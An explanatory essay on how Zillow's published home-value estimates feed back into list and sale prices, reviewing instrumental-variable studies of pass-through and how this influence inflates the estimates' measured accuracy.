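# When published AI forecasts move the outcomes they predict

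## Home-value estimates and forecasts that change their own outcomes

Some forecasts change the outcomes they predict because people see them and act on them. Researchers have measured this most closely with online home-value estimates. For example, an owner who is thinking of selling looks up her house on Zillow, the leading American property website, and finds an estimate of $440,000. She sets her asking price close to it. A buyer sees the asking price and the estimate on the same page and makes an offer with both in mind. The house sells for $436,000, within about 1 percent of the estimate. The sale is then counted as evidence that the estimate was accurate, even though the estimate influenced the price.

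When a house sells for close to its published estimate, the software may well have valued it correctly from its size, age and location. But the seller and the buyer may also have relied on the estimate, in which case it partly caused the price that later confirmed it. The record of the sale looks the same in both cases.

### What the Zestimate is

An automated valuation model is software that estimates what a home would sell for. Zillow's model, the Zestimate, went online in February 2006 with values for 40 million homes and monthly updates, according to Zillow's *Building the Neural Zestimate*. Zillow now publishes estimates for about 116 million American homes and updates them several times a week. The estimates come from a neural network, a model with many internal weights that a computer adjusts until the outputs fit past examples. Its inputs include county and tax-assessor records, facts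 that owners enter, and feeds from brokerages and hundreds of multiple listing services (the local databases where agents post homes for sale). An owner who reports a missing bathroom may therefore see the estimate change, but Zillow's staff cannot change an individual home's estimate by hand.

Zillow's current design dates from June 2021. Before that, Zillow ran a chain of separate models, typically one set for each county or similar area. These models estimated how local prices had moved, restated old sales at current prices, related those prices to the homes' features, and blended the results. The newer system does all of this in one national model. It assigns each home to map squares of several sizes to capture differences between neighborhoods as well as between states, and it splits time into a long-run trend and a yearly cycle.

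The model also produces a range. In one of Zillow's examples, an estimate of $260,503 comes with a range of $226,638 to $307,394, or from 13 percent below the estimate to 18 percent above it. Zillow withholds the estimate when the range is too wide. Even a range narrow enough to publish can leave a seller considerable room to choose a price, and the estimate is an obvious place to start.

Many people can see that number. Zillow (2025) reported an average of 250 million unique users a month across its apps and sites in the third quarter of 2025, although many of them will have come to look at rentals or just to browse.

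Zillow's Zestimate is in effect a forecast of the price a home would fetch in an ordinary full-value sale. Zillow describes it as an estimate of what a home is worth today, and warns that it is no substitute for a professional appraisal. But nobody can observe a home's worth directly, so Zillow tests its model on sales that take place after the period covered by the training data. It puts the median error at 1.83 percent for homes on the market and 7.01 percent for the rest. Zillow can score only the estimates for homes that sell. Several million do each year, a small fraction of those with an estimate.

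Zillow says Zestimates are "designed to track the market, not drive it". The company may sincerely intend this, but the estimates could still affect the market. Zillow also recommends using them to help make decisions about a home, including what price to ask or offer. The estimates can improve those decisions only by changing some of them, which will also change prices by an amount that has to be measured.

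### The five steps of a sale

To see where an estimate could have an effect, it helps to take a sale apart. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, tracked about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh from March 2019 to March 2021, copying the details from each home's Zillow page roughly every two weeks. They describe a typical sale as a sequence of five steps:

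1. **Estimate before listing.** The home is off the market and has an off-market estimate. The model has public records, past sales and whatever the owner has entered. It may have no information about a new kitchen.
2. **List price.** The owner decides to sell, consults the estimate among other things, and chooses an asking price.
3. **Updated estimate.** The home goes on the market. The estimate changes to take in the list price and any new facts in the listing, and becomes an on-market estimate.
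4. **Sale price.** Buyers see the list price and the updated estimate together, tour the home and bid. One of them agrees on a price with the seller.
5. **Estimate after the sale.** The sale price enters Zillow's data. The estimate for that home changes again, and so may the estimates for similar homes nearby.

People make the decisions at the second and fourth steps, and software responds at the third and fifth. Averages from Pittsburgh illustrate the early steps. The estimate averaged about $223,000 before listing, sellers asked about $253,000 on average, and the average estimate after listing was about $249,000. The estimate had moved most of the way to the asking price, though better information about the homes may explain part of the rise.

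Zillow used to use the asking price less directly. In *Home Value Estimates*, an analysis of homes listed around Seattle in the winter of 2016–17, Zillow argued that an estimate should be independent of both buyer and seller, since neither is neutral. The Zestimate at that time combined several smaller models, none of which used the list price. The system used the list price only to help choose among their results. For example, if the models produced $40,000, $50,000 and $100,000, and the system had initially selected $50,000, an asking price of $95,000 would make it switch to $100,000, because one model had produced a figure close to the asking price without using it.

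In the same analysis, Zillow criticized Redfin, a competing property site, for deriving its estimates for listed homes from their list prices. A seller in Irmo, South Carolina, had mistakenly listed a $129,900 home at $129,900,000, and Redfin's estimate rose above $130 million while the Zestimate stayed near $120,000. The home sold for $130,000. Zillow compared Redfin's practice to asking a car seller what price he plans to ask and then presenting his answer as an estimate. Such an estimate will usually be close to the sale price, but it is much less clear that it adds anything to the list price.

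Two years later, Zillow's *Introducing a new and improved Zestimate algorithm*, dated June 27, 2019, announced that the model would now directly use a home's list price, listing description and number of days on the market, along with software that judges the home's quality from photographs. This is sensible because sellers know things about their homes that public records omit, and the list price reflects some of that knowledge. But the list price also reflects any influence the earlier estimate had on the seller. If an owner raises her asking price because of a high Zestimate, the higher price now helps keep the Zestimate high, and buyers see that estimate.

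Sellers and buyers both respond to the estimate, but sellers respond far more strongly. Fu and colleagues found that a 1 percent rise in the estimate before listing raises the list price by 0.733 percent, while a 1 percent rise in the updated estimate raises the sale price by 0.081 percent at a given list price. The last step closes a feedback loop, in which the forecast moves outcomes and those outcomes become data for the next forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on the subject, describes the same loop in machine learning generally, where a model's predictions influence its surroundings, the surroundings generate new data, and developers retrain the model on that data.

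### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

Machine-learning researchers call a forecast "performative" if publishing it changes the chance or size of what it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) cites a more everyday example, the influence of election forecasts on turnout. The direction of that influence is hard to predict, because a forecast lead might draw some voters to the front-runner and others to the underdog.

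A published forecast is self-fulfilling if it moves the outcome toward itself, and self-defeating if it moves the outcome away. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an example of each. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it up. A home-value estimate could in principle have either effect, but one would naturally suspect that it draws prices toward itself.

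The American sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" and explained it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with a parable about a bank in 1932. A rumor spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors line up to withdraw their money, the line draws more depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predictions about Halley's comet do not affect its orbit. He also noted that once the bank has failed, whoever spread the rumor can cite the failure as proof of having been right all along. He mentioned the opposite type, which he named the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

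Merton required a self-fulfilling belief to be false at the outset. That fits a run on a solvent bank, but it fits a house price less well, because there may be no fact about the right price, to the nearest few thousand dollars, until somebody pays it. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, avoids this problem by allowing the initial belief to be "false or arbitrary" and asking what a different belief would have done. If a teacher's high expectations of a student are self-fulfilling, the student would have done worse under low expectations, whereas a student whose talent the teacher merely recognized would have done well regardless.

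Biggs adds a second condition, that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think the belief simply reflected reality. British drivers keep to the left because they expect others to, but they know that this is the reason, so Biggs does not count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The house sale would often meet this condition, because a seller who sees a price of $436,000 after an estimate of $440,000 has little reason to suspect that the estimate affected the price. Still, the looser definition is more useful for prices, with or without the misunderstanding, because an estimate can pull a price part of the way toward itself.

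In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can have an effect. A home-value estimate that sits unseen on a server is private in this sense and becomes public when it appears on a listing page. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) names Zillow's estimates, alongside models of stock prices, as forecasts that influence the prices they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* holds that forecasts are performative, meaning that they influence what they predict, whenever they concern people. This seems too broad, because an unseen estimate concerns somebody's home but has no effect on its price.

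### Why a close match proves so little

To look for a forecast's influence, we can compare what happened with the unpublished outcome, which is what would have happened had nobody seen the forecast. For a home, the unpublished outcome is the price it would have fetched without the estimate. We can't observe both prices because the same sale can't take place with and without a published estimate. Medical researchers can sometimes make a similar comparison using groups of patients. Biggs describes experiments in which one group knowingly receives a painkiller and another receives it secretly through an intravenous drip. The difference in pain between the groups shows the effect of belief.

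A related quantity is pass-through, the share of a change in the published forecast that appears in the outcome. It is zero when the forecast has no influence. A pass-through of 0.15 means that raising the estimate by $10,000 raises the price by $1,500.

Two accounts could explain why the house with the $440,000 estimate sold for $436,000. In the first, the seller and buyer ignored the estimate, so pass-through was zero, the unpublished outcome was also $436,000, and the software made a good forecast. In the second, the house would have sold for only $420,000 without the estimate, and pass-through was 0.8, an illustrative figure. The estimate was $20,000 above the unpublished outcome and raised the price by $16,000, again to $436,000. The two accounts give different sale prices only if the estimate changes. If Zillow had shown $460,000, the price would have stayed at $436,000 under the first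 account and risen to $452,000 under the second.

Data on more sales alone does not solve the problem. Across thousands of homes, estimates and prices rise and fall together because both depend on floor area, neighborhood and the state of the market. Fu and colleagues note that strong correlations could appear even if the Zestimate had no effect on anyone. Researchers can compare homes with the same recorded features, but sellers and buyers see things that the records leave out. These unrecorded details can also hide real influence. If a house looks poor in the records but has just been renovated, it will have a low estimate and a high list price, which makes sellers seem less responsive to estimates than they are.

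Researchers need an instrument, which is a source of change in the forecast that can affect the outcome only through the forecast. Zillow unintentionally provided several when it revised its algorithm in April, June and October 2019. Each time, the estimates for most homes shifted abruptly while the homes themselves stayed the same. If owners who listed soon afterward asked for more where the revision had raised the estimate, and for less where it had lowered it, the estimate is the likely reason. This inference assumes that sellers and buyers did not happen to change how much they valued features such as an extra bathroom at the same time and in the same way as the new algorithm did.

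## How far estimates move list prices and sale prices

The most detailed evidence on how estimates move prices comes from Fu and colleagues, who found a large effect on sellers and a small effect on buyers in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. Other researchers found a much smaller effect on sellers in the same cities, so the effect on the final price remains quite uncertain.

### How an algorithm update works as an instrument

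Suppose, to use invented figures, that the old algorithm added $15,000 to a home's estimate for a second bathroom and the new one adds $25,000. The update widens the gap in estimates between one-bathroom and two-bathroom homes by $10,000, even though the homes haven't changed. If the gap in asking prices is $7,000 wider among homes listed just after the update than among those listed just before it, sellers have passed on 70 percent of the change.

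Fu and colleagues did this with a long list of features at once, from floor area and age to roof type and architectural style. The calculation has two stages. The first predicts each home's estimate before listing, and lets the weight on every feature change after each of the three updates:

log(estimate) = features × weights that change at each update + neighborhood + city and date

The second stage puts this predicted estimate in place of the real one and relates it to the asking price:

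log(list price) = β × log(predicted estimate) + features × constant weights + neighborhood + city and date

The number of interest, β, is the percentage change in the list price that follows a 1 percent change in the estimate. When the list price is close to the estimate, β is nearly the same as pass-through in dollars. The second equation controls for the ordinary value of each feature, so only changes in the algorithm's weights determine β. The neighborhood terms remove lasting differences between areas, and the city and date terms remove overall movements in each city's market.

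Zillow announced the June update, but the researchers had to work out the dates of the other two from the graph of past values on each home's page. These graphs normally stay fixed, but most of them changed at once in April and again in October.

The analysis assumes that buyers and sellers did not change how they value features when Zillow updated its algorithm. This could be wrong, because Zillow updates the algorithm to make it more accurate, and an update may reflect a change in taste. Fu and colleagues reply that tastes change gradually, while an update changes the estimates abruptly. Their reply is convincing for homes listed within a few weeks of an update, but less so for homes listed months away from one. For example, buyers may pay more for central air conditioning in July than in April, and in a comparison that runs from spring to late summer, the difference would look like an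 effect of the June update.

### The effect on list prices

Across the listings from 2019, list prices rose by an average of 0.733 percent for each 1 percent increase in the estimate. When Fu and colleagues kept only homes listed within about a month before or after an update, the figure fell to 0.579 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data, are about 0.65 to 0.82 for the first figure and about 0.49 to 0.67 for the second.

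I put more weight on the lower figure, because seasonal changes in taste have less time to interfere, but it still implies a strong response. If an update raised the estimate on a $440,000 house by 5 percent, or $22,000, the owner would ask about $12,700 more. With the higher figure, 0.733, the owner would ask about $16,100 more. Leaving out the June update, the only one missing from the graphs of past values, hardly changes either result.

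A regression without the instrument gives about 0.64 for both groups of listings. In the narrow window, this is not significantly different from the result with the instrument. There is little sign that unrecorded renovations and similar details badly distorted the regression without the instrument.

The updates could also raise asking prices by changing who sells. An owner who was not planning to move may see a higher estimate and decide to list her home. Fu and colleagues do not study this possibility. They take the decision to list as given because they could not observe the private reasons behind it, such as job changes and school moves.

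The first version of the same paper, *Human-Algorithm Interactions* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022), used a different instrument. Zillow values a home partly by comparing it with similar homes, some of them in other neighborhoods, while a real estate agent usually picks three to five recent sales nearby. The instrument was the average estimate for comparison homes outside the seller's neighborhood that had appeared on the seller's Zillow page in no more than two of the six snapshots before listing. The researchers chose these homes because they probably influenced the algorithm but not the seller.

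This gave 0.66 for the effect on list prices, between the two later figures. The result was similar when the researchers used the comparison homes' actual sale prices, or defined "outside the neighborhood" as at least three miles away. This instrument is weaker if distant homes share a trend with the seller's home. If small condos become fashionable across Boston, their estimates will rise in every neighborhood, and a condo owner may ask more because her agent has noticed the fashion. An algorithm update is less open to this objection because it has a known date. The two instruments are very different, so their similar results are reassuring.

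### Why Zillow's history graphs mislead

Most researchers did not spend two years copying Zillow's pages. The easy alternative is the "Zestimate history" graph on each home's page, but Zillow calculates the whole curve by feeding old data into its newest model. The value plotted for March 2018 is therefore the current model's estimate for that date, which may be quite different from what the owner saw at the time.

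The difference can be large. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, give the example of a home in Boston. Its graph showed $122,000 for January 1, 2020 before an update that February, and $148,000 for the same day after the update, an increase of 21 percent.

If a study treats the second figure as the one people saw, random discrepancies between the two figures weaken the measured link between estimates and prices and make people look less responsive than they are. But the newer model was also trained on later sales, which can make people look more responsive. Suppose the owner of the Boston home had ignored the $122,000 estimate and asked $150,000 because of a new kitchen. If the model was later trained on that sale and the graph then showed $148,000, she would appear to have followed an estimate that did not exist when she chose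 her price.

Malik and Manzoor used this defect to measure errors in Zillow's estimates. They had snapshots of Zillow's pages from February 2019 to March 2020, so they could compare the old and new estimates for the same home on the same date. They treated the difference as the error in the estimate on display when the home was listed. They then matched homes whose estimates were more than 1 percent too high with homes whose estimates were more than 1 percent too low, based on recorded features and the newer estimate. After matching, the estimates were on average 7.1 percent too high in the first group and 7.1 percent too low in the second, a gap of 14.2 percent.

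If sellers passed on 58 percent of a change in the estimate, asking prices in the first group should have been about 8 percent higher, but they were only 1.4 percent higher. This works out to a pass-through of about 10 percent, roughly a sixth of what Fu and colleagues found in the narrow window, even though both studies cover the same three cities in much the same period.

Ordinary noise in the newer estimate does not explain the low figure. Among homes with the same new estimate, those with a higher old estimate are probably worth a little more, since the old model will have picked up something the new one missed. This would make sellers look more responsive to errors than they are. However, the figure could be too low if Zillow used a home's own list price or sale price when it recalculated the past estimate. The newer estimate would then already contain some of the old estimate's influence,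 and matching on it would remove part of the effect. Malik and Manzoor assume that Zillow did not do this, but Zillow does not publish enough about its model for outsiders to check.

The two studies may also be measuring responses to different kinds of change. When an update changes the value assigned to a second bathroom, it moves the estimates for many similar homes together. An owner who checks her neighbors' estimates or asking prices will then see what looks like confirmation of her own estimate. Malik and Manzoor compare homes with similar recorded features, so more of the gap they find is likely to come from errors specific to one home. An agent who knows of a few nearby sales could easily correct such an error. If so, sellers would follow a general revaluation much more closely than an isolated mistake. Neither study tests this explanation, but if it holds, both results could be roughly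 right.

### The effect on buyers' bids

Buyers see the list price as well as the estimate, so researchers try to measure the estimate's effect on the sale price among homes with the same list price. Fu and colleagues found an effect of 0.081 percent for each 1 percent increase in the updated estimate. At that rate, raising the estimate for our $440,000 house by $22,000 would add about $1,800 to the sale price if the list price stayed the same.

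This result comes from only 1,059 sales. The researchers left out Austin because Texas does not require sellers to disclose sale prices. For the other cities, they needed the estimate that buyers saw soon after the home was listed, since a later one might already reflect what had happened to the listing. They therefore kept only homes whose pages they had copied within three days of listing, and excluded any already under contract. They also had to leave out the April update because dates were missing from the early data.

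With so few sales, the confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 0.16. The narrow window gives a slightly larger effect, 0.097, from just 556 sales. The October update alone gives a smaller effect, 0.054, which is not statistically significant. The confidence interval for October includes the main estimate of 0.081, so the two results do not contradict each other. But the weaker October result means that the evidence for an effect on buyers depends heavily on the June update.

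After adjusting for how far each asking price stood above the newer estimate, Malik and Manzoor found that homes with overestimates sold for 1.2 percent more than homes with underestimates. Dividing by the 14.2 percent gap gives a pass-through of 0.085, which lends some support to the almost identical later figure from Fu and colleagues. The studies overlap in places and dates, so this confirmation is not fully independent, and its confidence interval is wide. Still, the studies agree much more closely about buyers than about sellers.

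In the first version of their paper, Fu and colleagues estimated a much larger effect, 0.26, using distant comparison homes as the instrument. That estimate has the advantage of using 11,982 sales, but it is more exposed to shared trends because some weeks pass between listing and sale. If condos become more popular during that time, buyers will pay more for a condo at a given list price, whatever its estimate. I therefore think 0.08 is a better guess than 0.26, although it rests on little data.

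The first version also compared homes whose updated estimate was just above the list price with homes where it was just below. For a home listed at $400,000, the estimate could be at most $400 above the list price in the first group and at most $4,000 below it in the second. If chance decides which side of the line an estimate falls on, the two groups should otherwise be alike. The researchers found no clear difference in sale price. This is weak evidence about pass-through because the estimates in the two groups differed by at most about 1 percent. Even a pass-through of 0.26 would have moved prices by less than 0.3 percent, well within the margin of error of nearly 4 percent.

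### From the estimate to the final price

In the later version of the paper by Fu and colleagues, a 1 percent higher list price goes with a 0.939 percent higher sale price. Multiplying this by the 0.733 for list prices gives a rough estimate of the total effect, about 0.69. Buyers' reactions to the updated estimate would add a little more.

Malik and Manzoor directly measured an estimate's total effect on the sale price, without holding the list price fixed. Overvalued homes in their study sold for 2.2 percent more than undervalued ones, a pass-through of about 0.15 (confidence interval roughly 0.07 to 0.24). If an estimate rose by $22,000, a pass-through of 0.15 would raise the sale price by about $3,300, compared with about $15,200 for a pass-through of 0.69.

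The higher figure is probably much too high, because the 0.939 is not a causal effect. Fu and colleagues say that measuring the effects of both the estimate and the list price would take two instruments, and they had one only for the estimate. Better houses have both higher list prices and higher sale prices. An owner who asks $16,000 more because she has added a bedroom will probably get most of it. She will probably get less of it if she raised the price because Zillow changed its algorithm, since the house is no better and buyers can compare it with others down the street.

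Buyers seem to resist high list prices that stem from overestimates. In a Georgia State University dissertation, *Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market*, Chung (2022) found that owners of homes with estimates that were too high listed them at inflated prices and later cut those prices by 2 percent. The homes still sold for more than similar homes with estimates that were too low, so some of the error carried over into sale prices, even though the owners got less than they first asked.

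Chung also found that owners of overvalued homes were more likely to withdraw them from the market. Withdrawn homes have no sale price, so studies of sale prices leave them out. If the owners who withdrew were mostly those whose high asking prices had failed to attract buyers, the remaining sales would make overestimates look more profitable than they were.

However, resistance from buyers cannot fully explain the difference between the two main studies. To get from 0.733 to a total of 0.15, sale prices would have to take up only about a fifth of any increase in asking prices that came from the estimate. But Malik and Manzoor found a small effect on asking prices too, so the two studies' findings already differ on how sellers respond to the estimate.

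| Effect | Study | Pass-through | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate on list price | Fu and colleagues, later version, all 2019 | 0.73 | 17,364 listings |
| Estimate on list price | Fu and colleagues, later version, narrow window | 0.58 | 10,492 listings |
| Estimate on list price | Fu and colleagues, first version | 0.66 | 24,622 listings |
| Estimate on list price | Malik and Manzoor | 0.10 | 7,670 listings |
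| Updated estimate on sale price, list price held fixed | Fu and colleagues, later version | 0.08 | 1,059 sales |
| Updated estimate on sale price, list price held fixed | Fu and colleagues, first version | 0.26 | 11,982 sales |
| Estimate on sale price, list price held fixed | Malik and Manzoor | 0.08 | 2,414 sales |
| Estimate on sale price, total | Malik and Manzoor | 0.15 | 2,414 sales |

The best single figure for the total effect is 0.15, because it is the only one based on a direct comparison of sale prices. It could be too low if Zillow's recalculated estimates contain information from the sales themselves. The 0.69 is better treated as a rough upper bound.

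Several other studies agree that estimates matter but don't narrow this range. Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, examined 120,482 homes sold around Philadelphia between May 2017 and May 2019 and found that sale prices responded to changes in the estimate that came from outside the local market. This adds a fourth city to the evidence. However, Fu and colleagues warn that earlier Zestimate research, in which they include Yu's, relied largely on the recalculated history graphs.

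*Information Technology in the Property Market* also reports that Zillow's estimates strongly predict sale prices after controlling for home and neighborhood characteristics, with some evidence of a direct effect. In *The Impact of Public Information on Housing Market Decisions*, Jeon, Seiler and Seo (2023) found that information available when each home was first listed helped explain its sale price, its time on the market and the chance that the seller would revise the asking price. Using information from that time avoids one of the problems with old estimates, but a good estimate would help explain these outcomes even if nobody had looked at it.

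These pass-through figures describe the effect of a higher or lower estimate. Publishing an estimate may also affect prices by making people more certain of a home's value. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, a study in the journal *Marketing Science*, finds that the Zestimate makes sellers more patient and leads them to hold out for higher prices. An owner who had guessed $440,000 may refuse an offer of $425,000 once she sees the same figure as her guess on Zillow. Comparing high estimates with low ones would miss this effect, because it comes from having an estimate at all.

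### Time to sale

A high estimate could make a home sell more slowly or faster. It encourages the owner to ask for more, which tends to put buyers off. But once the asking price is set, a high estimate makes it look like a bargain.

Fu and colleagues originally reported a strong effect of the second kind. Among homes with the same list price, a 1 percent higher estimate cut the time to contract by 3.9 percent. Homes with an estimate just above the list price also went under contract 17.4 percent sooner than homes with an estimate just below it. If this is right, buyers care a lot about whether the estimate is above or below the list price, even when the two are almost identical.

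One problem with that comparison is that updated estimates equal or exceed the list price more often than they fall below it. An estimate below the list price may be a sign that something is wrong with the asking price, and buyers may have noticed this without the estimate. The researchers checked that the two groups had similar list prices, earlier estimates and recorded features, which reduces this worry but does not rule out differences that only a visitor would see.

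The later version of the paper does not support the large effect. Fu and colleagues used the algorithm updates as the instrument and found no clear change in the time to a contract or to closing. For each 1 percent increase in the estimate, their interval for the time to a contract runs from a 1.0 percent reduction to a 0.7 percent increase, which excludes the 3.9 percent effect, at least for Boston and Pittsburgh. They found a significant reduction only when they included estimates collected up to five days after listing, some of which may already reflect early interest from buyers.

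Malik and Manzoor found that overvalued homes sold about four days sooner than undervalued ones, but the evidence was weak. Based on the original 3.9 percent, the difference should have been about 11 days, given estimates 14.2 percent apart and an average of 28 days to sell. Chung found that overpricing after a high estimate delayed the sale by three days. These results conflict, so it isn't possible to say whether high estimates speed up sales or slow them down.

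Other kinds of software may have a clearer effect on how quickly properties sell. *AI Copilots in Real Estate*, which used 2018 and 2019 data from 18 Chinese cities, found that access to AI assistants shortened time on the market and made a sale within three months more likely. But it measured the effect of access to the assistants, not of a change in valuation.

### Who relies on estimates most

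Sellers appear to rely more on the estimate when they have little other information about prices. In the first version of their paper, Fu and colleagues found a pass-through to list prices of 0.88 in Austin, 0.64 in Boston and 0.55 in Pittsburgh. An owner in Austin usually needs an agent to find out what her neighbors' homes sold for, while owners in the other two cities can look it up. Sellers followed the estimates more closely in Austin even though the estimates there are probably worse, since Zillow has fewer sale prices to work with.

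Austin differs from the other cities in many ways, so the researchers also compared neighborhoods within Boston and Pittsburgh. Pass-through was about 0.60 in neighborhoods where homes varied widely and 0.53 where they varied moderately. This makes sense, because the sale of the house next door is less informative when that house is twice the size. Sellers also responded slightly more when Zillow displayed a wider range around its estimate, which is surprising because a wide range means the estimate may be off.

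Some people seem to take account of mistakes they can see. Users responded less to a home's estimate when the estimates for comparable homes in the same community had been far from their actual list or sale prices. An owner may pay little attention to a percentage range but remember that Zillow's estimate for the house across the road was off by $60,000.

Yu found a similar pattern in sale prices around Philadelphia, where people relied more on the Zestimate when their private information made it harder to agree. Yu suggests the estimate helps because both sides can see it. A buyer and a seller who disagree about the value of an old house with an unusual layout may settle near the published number because neither of them chose it.

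Malik and Manzoor found the greatest reliance on the estimates among cheap homes. They put the total pass-through to sale prices at 0.5 for homes worth about $50,000, compared with 0.1 for homes worth about $500,000. They suggest that small homes are more standardized and that the people who trade them may depend more on the estimate. Both figures come from a single trend line fitted to all the sales, not from separate studies of cheap and expensive homes. The average estimate in the data was about $434,000 and the lowest was about $25,000, so $50,000 is near the bottom of the range. The conclusion that reliance falls as prices rise is fairly safe, but the 0.5 is much less certain than the average of 0.15.

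The direction of an error may matter as well. Fu and colleagues compared each home's estimate with the value suggested by comparable homes within a mile. Asking prices followed the estimate most closely when it was near that value, less closely when it was more than 20 percent above it, and least closely when it was more than 20 percent below it. Buyers, too, seemed to pay less attention to an estimate well below the list price. These are correlations, calculated without the instrument, but the pattern is plausible, at least for sellers, who have good reason to explain away a low estimate and little reason to question a high one. If sellers do behave this way, an average pass-through will understate the effect of estimates that are too high and overstate the effect of those that are too low.

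## How influence flatters measured accuracy

When a seller or buyer relies on an estimate, the sale price moves toward it, which makes the estimate look more accurate than it was. At a pass-through of about 0.15, this distorts Zillow's error rates only modestly. On-market estimates are so accurate mostly because the model has new information from the listing, including the asking price.

### Measured and counterfactual error

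Let v be the unpublished price, z the published estimate, a the pass-through and p the sale price. If the sale price is a weighted mix of the unpublished price and the estimate, then

p = (1 − a)v + az + noise

The noise is luck in the particular sale, such as two buyers who both fall in love with the garden. The measured error is the estimate minus the sale price:

z − p = (1 − a)(z − v) − noise

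The counterfactual error is z − v, and influence multiplies it by 1 − a. The measured error is therefore 15 percent smaller than the counterfactual error when the pass-through, a, is 0.15, and 70 percent smaller when it is 0.7.

Suppose a house would have sold for $400,000 without an estimate, and Zillow publishes an estimate of $440,000. Leaving out luck, the results are:

| Pass-through | Sale price | Measured error | Counterfactual error |
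|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 0.15 | $406,000 | $34,000 | $40,000 |
| 0.7 | $428,000 | $12,000 | $40,000 |
| 1 | $440,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

The software is equally wrong in every row. If the measured error fell from $34,000 to $12,000 over a few years, people might have come to rely more on the same model, though an analyst would naturally credit a better one. In the last row, everyone pays the published number, so even a random estimate would have a measured error of zero. A self-defeating estimate has a negative pass-through and looks less accurate than it is. At a pass-through of −0.2, the house would sell for $392,000 and the measured error would be $48,000.

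The formula assumes that people respond to all errors in the same proportion, but they may not. In the data from Fu and colleagues, asking prices followed the estimate less closely when it was far from the value of comparable homes. If so, moderate errors shrink proportionally more than large ones, and influence would lower the median error, which Zillow advertises, more than the share of estimates that miss badly.

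### Luck in the sale price

Malik and Manzoor derive a version of the formula for many homes at once. They define a home's true value as its average price if the same home could be sold thousands of times without a published estimate. They measure errors by their variance, roughly the average squared error:

measured variance = (1 − a)² × (true error variance + δ × variance of private valuations)

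Private valuations are what individual sellers and buyers think a home is worth before they see the estimate. People settle much of their disagreement by touring homes and hearing offers, and δ is the fraction of the variance in that disagreement that remains in sale prices. In the simple version of the model, δ is one sixth.

With no influence, a is zero and the measured error is larger than the true one. Even a model that got every home's true value right would appear to make mistakes, because some homes sell above their true value by chance and others below it. A company that tests an unpublished model against sale prices will therefore understate the model's accuracy. Once the company publishes the estimates, both parts of the measured error shrink. Prices move toward the estimate, and they also vary less because everyone can refer to the same number.

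Whether the measured error ends up too small depends on how noisy sales were to begin with. The two effects cancel at a pass-through of about 0.07 if private valuations are typically as far off as the model's estimates, and at about 0.23 if they are typically twice as far off. Studies cited by Malik and Manzoor, from before pricing algorithms became common, put people's valuation errors at 5.3 to 16 percent, so either case is possible.

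A pass-through of 0.15 lies between those two values, so it isn't enough to determine whether Zillow's measured error is smaller or larger than the distance between its estimates and true values. It implies only that the measured error is smaller than it would have been if Zillow had not published the same estimates.

### Why the on-market rate is so low

As of July 2025, Zillow's median error was 1.83 percent for homes on the market and 7.01 percent for homes off the market, or about $8,100 and $30,800 on a home that sells for $440,000. About 84 percent of on-market estimates fall within 5 percent of the sale price, compared with 39 percent of off-market estimates. One in six off-market estimates misses by more than 20 percent.

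The rates have changed little since. In *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, Firks (2026) reports rates of 1.78 and 7.20 percent from Zillow's page as of August 8, 2026. Firks, a real estate agent in Illinois, advises sellers to write down the Zestimate before listing, because afterward it is "closer to an echo" of their own asking price.

Zillow's estimate of a home's price can become more accurate after the home is listed, for three reasons. The listing gives Zillow better facts about the home, such as the correct floor area and photographs of a new kitchen. It also gives Zillow the list price. Finally, buyers see the updated estimate and may bid toward it.

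The third reason can explain only a small part of the difference. A pass-through of 0.08 would reduce a 7 percent error to about 6.4 percent, and a pass-through of 0.15 would reduce it to about 6.0 percent. Reaching 1.83 percent through influence alone would require a pass-through of about 0.74. The highest estimate of buyers' response at a given list price is 0.26, and the better estimates are close to 0.08.

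Zillow's figures for metropolitan areas suggest that the list price matters a great deal. The off-market error is 11.37 percent in Pittsburgh and 6.74 percent in Boston, but the on-market errors are almost identical, at 2.39 and 2.45 percent. If on-market estimates in both places stay close to list prices, Pittsburgh's much larger off-market error makes little difference once a home is listed. The evidence is not conclusive, because listings could also narrow the gap by supplying better facts about homes if Pittsburgh's public records are especially poor.

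The timing of the test also raises measured accuracy. Sacramento Appraisal Blog's *Two things to understand about Zillow's accuracy rate* (2019) quotes Zillow's rule at the time, which compared the sale price with the Zestimate "on or before the sale date". According to Firks, Zillow now uses the last estimate before the home goes under contract. Under either rule, an estimate that was far too high on the day of listing can fall with the seller's price cuts and be scored as accurate.

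Inman's *What's the deal with Zillow changing its Zestimates* (2018) describes a house in Carmichael, California, that was listed for $380,000 with a Zestimate of $380,414. When it went under contract for $335,000, the Zestimate promptly dropped to $346,364. The first estimate, the one a seller would have had when choosing an asking price, was 13.6 percent above the contract price, and the second was 3.4 percent above it.

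### How much error influence could hide

The off-market estimate can affect both the seller and the buyer, so the relevant figure is its total pass-through. If that is 0.15, a measured error of 7 percent would correspond to a counterfactual error of about 8.2 percent. If it is 0.69, the rough upper bound from Fu and colleagues' results, the counterfactual error could be as high as 23 percent. It would be lower if luck in individual sales accounts for some of the measured error.

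An error of 23 percent is hard to believe because it would make a model trained on millions of sales less accurate than the ordinary people in the older valuation studies, who worked without an algorithm. A figure of 8 or 9 percent is much more plausible.

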